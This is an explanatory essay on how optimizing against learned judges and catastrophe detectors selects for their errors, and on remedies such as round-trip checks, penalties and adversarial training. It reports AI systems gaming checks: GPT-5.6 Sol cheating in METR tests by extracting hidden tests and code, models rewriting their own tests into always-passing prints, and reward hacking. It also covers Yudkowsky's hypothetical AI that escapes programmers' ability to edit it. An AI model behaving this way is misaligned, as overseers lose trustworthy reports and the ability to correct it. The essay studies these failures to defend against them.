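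On a task called Wall, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. The plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after the standard 30, and 28% after an extended run of 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 rounds. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent finished on the wrong side of the wall.

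Tian and colleagues compare planners by taking the problems that the plan from at least one round solved and calculating the share that the final plan fails, which they call the adversarial rate. On Wall with DINO-WM, the cross-entropy method produced a working plan in at least one round for 122 problems, and the final plan failed 64 of them (52%). In all 61 cases where the researchers could compare a working plan with the failing one that replaced it, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

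The test covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used a second planner called MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost.

| Task and world model | Planner | Solved problems that the final plan fails | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | MPPI | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall, DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 64 of 122 | 52% |
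| Reacher, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | MPPI | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube, LeWM | MPPI | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| PushT, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | MPPI | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 3 of 48 | 6% |
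| PushT, DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. So a long search against a learned model doesn't always end badly, and results can differ between tasks even with the same planner and world model. LeWM with the cross-entropy method lost 47% on Reacher but 8% on PushT.

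The adversarial rate probably makes long searches look somewhat worse than they are. A problem counts as solved if any one of 30 plans solved it, so it can later count as lost by chance if its plans end near the edge of the goal. Later rounds also solve new problems, which offsets some of the losses. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube to a target, the final plan failed 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, but overall success fell only from 68% in the best round to 64%. On Wall with DINO-WM, overall success fell by about 25 of 148 problems from its best round, which is fewer than the 64 that count as lost but still a large drop for a search that was supposed to help.

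### Why the predictions did not give the failures away

If adversarial plans looked odd, a detector could reject them. Tian and colleagues tried several scores that might separate failing plans from working ones on Wall and Cube. For each score, they report the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. This probability is 1 if the score separates the plans perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

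- The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube.
- The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example got 0.47 and 0.46.
- The best of several other novelty scores got 0.56 and 0.63.
- Two scores that used the planned actions instead of the prediction got at most 0.63 on Wall, where failing plans often contained unusually large actions, and at most 0.56 on Cube.

The low figures make sense because the planner has spent 30 rounds selecting plans whose predicted ending looks like the goal, so the predicted endings of the failures look like the goal too. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as real images are.

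This matters for a catastrophe detector, which usually takes the same predictions as input. But the experiment's scores were general measures of cost and novelty, and a classifier trained on many examples of failed plans might do better.

### What the planner had exploited

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units for each unit of action in the images, but one unit in the stored positions. The world model learned both, and so underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. The search exploited this error with actions that were too large.

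The model's validation loss, its error on held-out data, looked normal, probably because the held-out data contained the same mistake. A planner with no information about the labels still found plans that depended on the mistake.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained the model further on corrected positions. Success rose from 39% to 82%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The same amount of extra training on the original labels hardly helped, with 42% success on a set of 50 problems, compared with 84% for the corrected labels.

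A labelling mistake would explain the two highest rates in the table, both from DINO-WM on Wall, but engineers who avoid such mistakes could still have the problem. The researchers report no such mistake for Cube, where 97% of the planned actions stayed within the range of the training data. The adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

The researchers also measured how the search shifts from choosing good plans to choosing plans the model misjudges. On Wall, they executed 50 candidates from a given round and compared predicted with true costs. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates reflected a difference in true cost at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. By then the remaining candidates all looked good, so the choice among them depended mostly on the model's mistakes.

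### The round-trip check

Unlike a suspicious image or answer, a plan comes with actions that can be used to check it. Tian and colleagues do this with what they call a round-trip check. The world model predicts states from the planned actions, and a small second network infers the actions from those states. If the inferred actions don't match the planned ones, the prediction is probably wrong.

The world models in the study predict one state for every block of five actions, and two states alone don't determine the five actions between them. An agent that moves three units left and then five right ends up in the same place as one that moves two right. On tasks like Wall, the states determine only the sum of the actions. On TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms, the second network predicted the sum of a block's actions almost perfectly from the states before and after it, but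 predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average would.

For a plan with $H$ blocks $a_t$ and predicted states $\hat z_t$, the mismatch is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the second network and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in the block. Suppose a block moves the agent 10 units to the right in total, but the second network recovers a move of 6 from the predicted states. The block then contributes $(6-10)^2 = 16$ to the sum. The planner minimises the predicted cost $\hat c$ plus a multiple of the mismatch, $\hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$, so it now has to find plans that look good and also agree with their own predictions.

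The check doesn't have to identify an adversarial plan on its own. The planner only ranks candidates for one problem at a time, so the penalty has to be larger for the adversarial plan than for the working one by enough to reverse the order:

$$\lambda\,\big[r(a^{\text{adv}}) - r(a^{\text{work}})\big] > \hat c(a^{\text{work}}) - \hat c(a^{\text{adv}}).$$

On Wall, the check raised the success rate of the final plan from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Training the second network for Wall took under five minutes, and planning took 0.2% longer. On JEPA-WM's version of Wall, success with the MPPI planner rose from 56% to 94%. All seven combinations with high adversarial rates improved, five of them statistically significantly. The smallest gain was on Reacher, from 37% to 41%. Actions in Reacher are torques on an arm's joints, so their effects don't simply add up.

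### How the other remedies compare

Tian and colleagues also tested simpler remedies. The table shows the success of the final plan with the cross-entropy method. They report results for the ensemble and the corrected labels on Wall only.

| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Clipping actions to the range of the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Early stopping | 56% | 68% | 77% |
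| Penalty for disagreement within an ensemble | 61% | – | – |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Labels corrected with the simulator | 82% | – | – |
| Labels corrected from the images | 85% | – | – |

Clipping removes the oversized actions that caused problems on Wall, but a search can still combine permitted actions in ways the model mispredicts. Clipping made the planner worse on Cube and TwoRoom.

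Early stopping works fairly well for such a simple measure. The researchers chose the stopping round on separate problems, and on Wall and Cube that round did as well as the best one chosen with hindsight. But stopping early leaves problems that need a longer search unsolved, so it can't match a repaired planner that runs for all 30 rounds.

The ensemble consisted of five versions of the world model's predictor. The planner penalized plans on which their predictions differed, on the assumption that models' predictions differ where the models lack data. This helps with errors that vary between models. If the retrained versions learned from the same mislabelled positions, they would tend to make the same wrong prediction, which the penalty would not catch.

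Correcting the labels worked best, as one would expect of a remedy that removes the cause. Someone has to find the cause first, and in this case the planner's failures helped to reveal it.

The round-trip check has limits too. It lowered the success rate of several planners that had few problems to begin with, from 67% to 52% in the worst case (PushT with JEPA-WM). It can also become less effective with more search. When the researchers doubled the number of rounds on Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, possibly because the extra search found errors that the check doesn't catch. The check remained effective on Cube, where 60 rounds gave 82% success, and on all three tasks when they tripled the number of candidates per round.

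### Missed goals are not catastrophes

Robots usually execute part of a plan, observe the result and plan again, which recovers much of the loss. On Wall, the standard procedure also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. With that limit, the first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan raised the total to 88%. The round-trip check added only one percentage point. On TwoRoom, replanning raised success from 77% to 85%. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check brought it to 81%.

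Replanning helps with ordinary tasks, because an agent on the wrong side of a wall can turn round. But it works only if the agent can try again after a bad plan, and a catastrophe rules that out. For a plan that must not fail even once, the 54% for the first plan is more relevant than the 88% after the second.

Every failure in the study was a missed goal, such as a cube in the wrong place, rather than a catastrophe, and the planners had no catastrophe detector to pass. The results show that a common kind of search can select for a model's errors, but not how often planners would get dangerous plans past a detector. For that, a planner would need a model or detector that overlooks harm, rather than a model that exaggerates success, and the experiments don't show which error is more common. Designers already build safety filters on learned world models of this kind, so researchers could test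 the difference directly.

The testing method is also hard to apply in the real world. Tian and colleagues suggest trying a planner on about 50 problems and executing its plan after every round. In a simulator this only takes time, but outside one it would mean carrying out the catastrophic plans to count them. A simulator only helps if it is accurate where the planner's own model was wrong.

### Learned judges of language models

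Language models provide much more data on how optimization affects a learned test. Developers train a judge, often called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then select or train for answers that the judge scores highly. There is usually no world model, because the judge scores the answer itself. But the search can find the judge's mistakes in the same way, because the language model generates candidates and the judge's scores determine which ones count as good.

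*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the standard reference. Gao and colleagues needed so many measurements that human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized answers against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller models' own scores kept rising.

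For best-of-n selection, they fitted the gain in gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here $d^2$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the selected answers differ from those the language model would ordinarily give. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it in a new experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. They fitted a slightly different formula for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model step by step.

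Regressional Goodhart with independent, thin-tailed errors can't explain the fall. Some of the judge's errors must either have thicker tails or get worse as the answers become more extreme.

Judges did better when they were larger or had more training data. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model did not exploit the judge noticeably more than a smaller one, contrary to what the researchers expected. A penalty for moving away from the original answers had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

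### More data helps slowly

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and had each judge pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. They recorded the highest true gain each judge achieved at any amount of selection, again treating a large reward model's scores as the truth.

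The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If gain were directly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling it would require raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because $\log M$ fitted the measurements almost as well and occasionally slightly better.

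Their theory explains the slow growth. In it, answers have independent, normally distributed values, and the data show only which of two answers is better. With standard deviation $\sigma$ and a divergence budget of $K$, no selection rule can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of the answers in the data that are relevant to a given question. Past a certain point, a larger $K$ adds nothing, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to tell the best answers apart. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A faster increase risks optimizing for the judge's errors.

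Their results concern average quality, while a catastrophe detector must classify a few extreme cases correctly. But they suggest that designers shouldn't expect ten times the data to support close to ten times the gain.

### Judges in 2026

Later work found the rise and fall in a more practical setting. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions. A weaker model scored each answer against a written list of criteria, and every 20 training steps a stronger model scored answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, scores from the stronger model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while scores from the weaker model climbed to 72%. On the scientific questions, scores from the stronger model fell by more than 21 points from their peak.

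The stronger judge makes mistakes too. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge who was always too strict by the same amount would shift the whole curve without making it bend downward, but they acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the answers change could make it bend. As a remedy, they tried leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. This raised the largest model's late scores on the scientific questions by up to 7 points, but those scores still fell by at least 16 points from their peak.

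School mathematics problems have known answers, so measuring accuracy doesn't depend on a stronger judge that might itself be wrong. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models against judges that saw each problem and proposed solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, but the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates. In the most extreme pairing, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to essentially 100%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

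The wrong solutions that judges accept typically look competent. The strongest judge accepted one in which every step was correct until the final sum, which gave the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures as 31 instead of 41.

Wang then trained the same models with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct answers, so its flat accuracy under the better judges isn't evidence against those judges, though its collapse under the weak judges is evidence against the weak ones.

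Better judges were harder to fool, which is the most encouraging result. But even the strongest judge accepted about half of wrong answers after training, up from about a fifth before. That earlier error rate would have looked tolerable for many purposes.

Retraining the judge during optimization may not help for long. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a judge to match an expert model's scores. Each update restored the match, but training over-optimized the judge again within 200 steps. A judge that learned from the expert model's written comments as well as its scores was significantly more robust.

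An imperfect judge doesn't have to produce any of these curves. If it scores every answer exactly one point too high, it still ranks them perfectly and selection does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found four possible patterns: true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on whether the judge's errors favour the answers that selection favours.

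*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the danger before training. Researchers keep an answer key hidden from both the judge and the language model. They multiply the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts by the share of answers that are wrong. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and 40% of answers are wrong, the risk score is 0.08. The score is meant only for ranking settings by risk, and it requires questions with known answers, which for plans means knowing which ones would have been catastrophic.

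### When cheating changes the measurement

The same difficulty now affects tests of what AI systems can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

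GPT-5.6 Sol often passed METR's tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

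The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

- As failures, which is METR's usual rule, they gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- As successes, they gave more than 270 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

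METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so 270 hours was probably much too high.

The tests checked whether the work had been done, and the model found ways to pass them without doing it. METR could correct only for the cheating it detected, so any cheating it missed would have counted as success. However, this wasn't a planner searching against a catastrophe detector, and METR notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

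METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt enough to catch. It also warned that a future model with much less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to evade detection.

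## Why might forbidding each bad plan lead only to the next one?

If people forbid a dangerous plan that the detector passed and search again, the planner may find a similar plan that is also dangerous. The planner chose the first plan because it scored well, and similar plans often score well for the same reason. The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the alignment reference site Arbital.

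Suppose a planner ranks plan X highest, but its designers consider X bad. They add a penalty P that they think covers everything wrong with X. The planner may then choose X′, the plan most like X that doesn't trigger P.

Say a planner scores "give people heroin" at 100, "give people cocaine" at 97 and "help people with chores" at 20. A penalty of 100 for heroin brings the first score down to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the planner switches to cocaine. To get help with chores, the designers have to penalise everything bad that scores above 20.

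After a bad plan X is forbidden, the planner searches only for a high score. The next plan it finds, X′, resembles X because it shares the features that made X score well.

### An AI told to make people happy

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of the state of people's brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As the programmers improve the AI and give it more computing power, it considers more options. Each time it plans something bad, they notice in time and add a penalty.

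| The AI plans to | The programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people cocaine, marijuana or other prohibited drugs |
| Research a new happiness drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate system that gives people heroin | Any machine forcibly giving people heroin |
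| Pay people to give others heroin | Anyone giving people happiness drugs without consent, with exceptions for psychiatric hospitals |
| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the sixth penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. It keeps improving until the programmers can no longer change its goal against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to make them produce extreme levels of natural opiates, and look after their twitching bodies. None of the penalties covers this plan, because it requires neither drugs nor persuasion.

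The patches all restrict the means, such as the substance, who gives it and whether the person agrees, but the goal still rewards the same brain state. The AI therefore keeps finding other routes to that state, even though each patch is reasonable and most are broader than the one before. Broad patches also have side effects. For example, the consent rule needed exceptions so that the AI wouldn't try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.

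Most of the story's assumptions favor the programmers. The programmers give the AI the goal they intended, they see every bad plan before the AI carries it out, and for a long time the AI lets them edit it. The ending depends on the AI becoming impossible to edit, because otherwise the programmers could add a seventh patch.

### When the argument applies

Yudkowsky expects the problem under three conditions:

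1. The system searches for plans by their consequences, or by some other criterion that can favour X′ for the same reason as X.
2. The domain is too rich for designers to be sure that they have described every relevant neighbour of X.
3. The system has no complete specification of what people value in that domain.

In tic-tac-toe, forbidding a bad plan need not lead to another, because the game is simple enough for designers to check every alternative. If they forbid a program to play in the centre, they can confirm that no other square is strategically equivalent. Banning only one corner would fail because the other three are equivalent by symmetry, but the designers can see that and ban all four.

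Chess is too rich for any player to list all the good moves, but its rules completely specify the game, including what counts as checkmate. A strong program therefore doesn't need a separate rule against each bad move, because it finds that those moves lose.

Yudkowsky also imagines an early chess program that keeps wasting its queen on the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid this, it may waste the queen on the left edge instead. The rules define winning exactly, but the program searches too poorly to connect losing the queen with losing the game. So an exact definition helps only if the planner can work out which plans satisfy it.

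Neither game tests the first condition, because both programs search. A program that played from a fixed list of moves would go to the next entry after a ban, and that entry might have nothing in common with the forbidden move.

A planner with a catastrophe detector meets the first condition by design and probably meets the second outside simple tasks. It is less certain to meet the third, because the detector needs a complete definition only of catastrophe, not of everything people value.

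### Why a quiet period proves little

In the happiness example, every patch works at first. The AI stops planning to give people heroin, and nothing bad happens until it thinks of something new. In symbols, let $A_i$ be the set of plans the AI can think of in round $i$, $U_i$ its score and $P_i$ the penalty that the programmers add after that round. The next plan is

$$X_{i+1} = \arg\max_{p \in A_{i+1}} \big[U_i(p) - P_i(p)\big].$$

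If the programmers test the patch while the AI still has only the options in $A_i$, they learn nothing about plans that are in $A_{i+1}$ but not in $A_i$.

Good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch is complete, because the AI may not yet have thought of a route the patch leaves open. Suppose the programmers think it equally likely that a patch blocks every bad route and that it leaves one open. If an open route has a 90% chance of going unused during the test, a test with no bad behaviour raises their confidence that the patch is complete only from 50% to about 53%. A longer test of the same AI may add little, because the AI may still not think of the route.

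Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed a quiet period of this kind in two small language models that they trained on programming problems and allowed to edit the code that tested their answers. In roughly the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but usually failed because their own solutions couldn't pass the rewritten versions. The models then turned to solving the problems honestly until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

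The models in this experiment stopped because their early attempts failed, not because anyone had patched anything, so the experiment is only an analogy to a ban. But someone who checked at step 20 could easily have concluded that the problem was over.

Wu and Tang also found that the relapse depended on how much reward the models could get without cheating. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to cheating. When they limited how many correct solutions counted towards each update, both models relapsed sooner. A period without cheating is therefore better evidence of a lasting fix when the planner has a good acceptable plan available.

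### People who obey the letter of the law

Yudkowsky compares the problem to how people respond when a government forbids a profitable practice. If they expect no punishment for obeying the letter of the law but not its spirit, they often switch to a very similar practice that is barely legal.

American truck tariffs are a good example. The United States has charged a 25% tariff on imported light trucks since 1964. Importers lowered the rate to 4% by shipping trucks without their cargo beds and attaching the beds after arrival. The government closed that loophole in 1980. Starting in 2009, Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats, so they qualified for the 2.5% rate on passenger vehicles. After the vans cleared customs, Ford removed the seats from those it meant to sell as cargo vans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the 25% rate applied, and in 2024 Ford agreed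 to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims.

The case fits the argument closely, because importers kept the trucks and changed only the feature that determined the tariff. But the analogy is weak in places, because the court considered what the vans were for, whereas a penalty term applies exactly as its designers wrote it, and because a company also has to consider fines and its reputation. Such cases also don't show how often a ban fails, since people write about loopholes much more than about companies that comply. Yudkowsky calls people obeying the law poor analogies for mathematical algorithms, and uses them only to show that the argument holds for some agents that respond to incentives.

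A reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an essay about Yudkowsky's argument, quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat on a case from the early 1980s. His program Eurisko helped him design fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to keep some ships in the rear as fuel tenders. A suggestion from Eurisko led Lenat to use warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982 to make such trades slower, but according to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new design was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

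In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers trained language models in simulated regulatory settings, such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and repeatedly patched the loopholes the models found. In five settings, the models kept finding new loopholes through all 100 rounds. Many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so later answers often used the same exploit in a way that better fit the patches' wording. However, the best scores came early, and the later answers that reused old exploits scored low. The patches may therefore have made the exploits less rewarding, even though they didn't end them.

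### What happens after a penalty

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) also tested directly whether penalising one fault in a language model produces another. The researchers trained a small model against a learned judge and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. Learned judges often favour long answers, and developers commonly try to correct this.

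The penalty worked as intended, reducing the average answer from 204 tokens to 170 at the highest setting. But the model became more confident and less accurate:

- Its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%.
- The probability that it stated more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

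Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the model's tendency to give in to a user's opinion didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages the model from expressing doubt, and judges tend to reward confident answers. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out the answer, which would explain some of the lost accuracy without any new exploit.

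The same researchers prove that tests on a fixed set of old answers can't show whether a patch removed a fault or replaced it with another, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the same patched judge removes the fault when optimization starts from one model but introduces a new fault when it starts from another, although every score on the old answers is the same. The difference appears only in the new answers each model gives after optimization. Designers of a catastrophe detector therefore have to run the planner against the patched detector and examine the plans the planner now returns, as well as check that the detector rejects the old bad plans.

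Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biased judges. None reported enough evidence to show that the fix had removed a bias without creating another, though twelve reported better true quality after training. The survey therefore shows that researchers rarely measure whether a fix replaces one bias with another, not that all 30 fixes failed.

A system that kept adding penalties during training did better. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to reply as a clinical counsellor. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and could add one penalty to a list. Another model checked every reply against the list. Without penalties, the score on an outside benchmark that runs from 1 to 6 peaked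 at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. With them, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The penalties led to a similar improvement in creative writing.

Over 200 steps, the system wrote 20 penalties for the counsellor, and it dropped a penalty when none of the replies it checked still showed the habit. Five of the penalties, from steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern explanations that the patient didn't ask for, such as how an exercise works or why sleep matters. This looks a lot like the nearest unblocked strategy problem. But the model that wrote the penalties may also have described one habit in several ways, although another check was supposed to remove duplicates.

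The penalties did reduce the total number of listed faults. At the end of training, replies averaged fewer than two with the penalties and more than four without them. The penalised model could still have developed faults missing from the list, but its better benchmark scores make it unlikely that these cancelled the gain. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the judge itself on the known habits and started again, the new model exploited the judge mostly through different habits.

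*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence against substitution. Models had to reach a target number by arithmetic and could edit both the problem and the code that tested the answer. After learning from a few examples of cheating, one model went on to cheat in most of its answers. When the researchers reduced the reward for passing the test with a wrong answer, cheating fell below 20% and the share of correct answers recovered.

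The improvement carried over to other programming tasks. On one set, the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15%. On another, it fell from 14% to 3%. The models cheated differently there, by copying expected answers into their code instead of disabling the test. So a penalty for one kind of cheating also reduced another kind.

Unlike the others, this penalty covered every possible cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can pass with a wrong answer only by changing a file it should have left alone, so designers can catch every case by comparing files. A correct answer also scored higher than a cheat, with 1 point compared with 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the size of the penalty. By contrast, Lamparth and colleagues penalised one symptom, length, and the judge still rewarded confident errors.

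Outside such experiments, AI agents have also got around restrictions, but one incident can't show whether the restriction caused the new behaviour or the agent would have tried it anyway.

### Why patching might still work

Patches can work without covering every bad plan, as long as the bad plans that remain score worse than an acceptable one. Ford, for example, avoided a US tariff on imported cargo vans by fitting them with seats and removing the seats after import. If that had cost more than it saved, the workaround would not have been worth using.

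Forbidding bad plans one at a time can succeed when few of them score higher than the best safe plan. In the million-plan example, about 3.6 missed catastrophes do so on average, so people who recognised them could forbid each in turn and soon reach a safe plan. With ten million candidates in the same proportions, the average is about 13. That is still a small number, but it grows as the planner searches more candidates, and someone has to recognise each catastrophe before the planner carries it out.

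A system might also learn the general rule behind its patches, the prohibitions added after each bad plan. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. After enough patches, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. The essay's more ambitious hope is that a robot could learn from rules such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it shouldn't imprison small children.

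One reader supports this hope because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be that button presses are good, which would give it a reason to seize the button. The essay's author apparently wrote later, without explaining why, that they no longer really agreed with the essay.

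Checking new plans with people could break the cycle more directly. Yudkowsky accepts that the happiness example might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking its plans, didn't deceive the programmers and let them change its goal. He doesn't want to rely on this, because a single lapse could be enough to cause disaster. People also have to understand the plans they approve, which is easy for "give people heroin" but may be much harder for a long technical plan whose harm appears only at the end.

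The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a comment on the Arbital page. He agreed that an AI that maximises an explicit goal with improvised exceptions looks "totally doomed", but doubted that sensible developers would build one. He expected them to work on designs that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that such designs would probably also end up searching for the best option at some point. A planner with a catastrophe detector is closer to the design they both reject, because it maximises a score subject to exceptions. Its defenders can answer that a general definition of catastrophe covers much more than a list of past mistakes. Yudkowsky prefers to list the kinds of plan an AI may use instead of the kinds it may not.

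## Can the detector's mistakes be found and removed first?

In principle, designers could find and remove the detector's mistakes by checking every possible plan before the planner runs and retraining the detector on each missed catastrophe until none remained. Paul Christiano described an idealised version of this idea in 2016 as "learning with catastrophes", and much subsequent research has aimed to make it practical.

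### Checking everything

In Christiano's model, an agent acts over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward and a transcript, the record of what the agent observed and did. The designers also have an oracle that can tell whether a given transcript is catastrophic. The oracle might be a person who reads transcripts, including invented ones, so training can begin before the agent acts in the world. No one has time to consult the oracle once the agent is acting, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure.

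Before each real episode, the designers run a loop:

1. Search all possible environments, and run the agent in each one to get a transcript.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none is, let the agent act.

This applies to a catastrophe detector if we treat the detector as the agent and each plan it judges as an environment. A catastrophe then occurs when the detector passes a plan it should have rejected.

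The loop ends if the learner is competent. Every transcript the search adds is a mistake by the learner, and a competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it settles on catastrophe-free behaviour. Suppose a detector starts with a million candidate rules, one of which is right, and always gives the majority verdict of the remaining rules. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the detector makes at most 19 mistakes, however many plans there are.

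That is more promising than forbidding bad plans one at a time, because the search also covers plans the planner hasn't produced yet. But the learner must be able to represent a correct rule. In the maze experiment, the planner's summary left out the position of the block, so a detector that used this summary could catch the hazard only by also rejecting the harmless case. The loop would still end, but the detector might be too strict to use.

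The bigger obstacle is the search in step 1, which grows exponentially with the number of steps in the environment. If an environment can produce any of ten observations at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

### Searching with an adversary

Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, which is a person or second system that tries to make the agent fail. In Christiano's version, the adversary takes the place of the environment. It receives a reward of +1 for a catastrophic transcript and −1 for a harmless one, and the agent trains on the catastrophic ones. Once the adversary has failed to cause a catastrophe a set number of times in a row, the agent acts in a real episode.

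A run of failed attempts to fool the detector is weaker evidence that it is reliable than it seems. If the attempts were random draws from the plans the detector will face, 3,000 of them without a miss would support a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000. But adversaries try the plans that occur to them, and a planner may search among plans they didn't think of.

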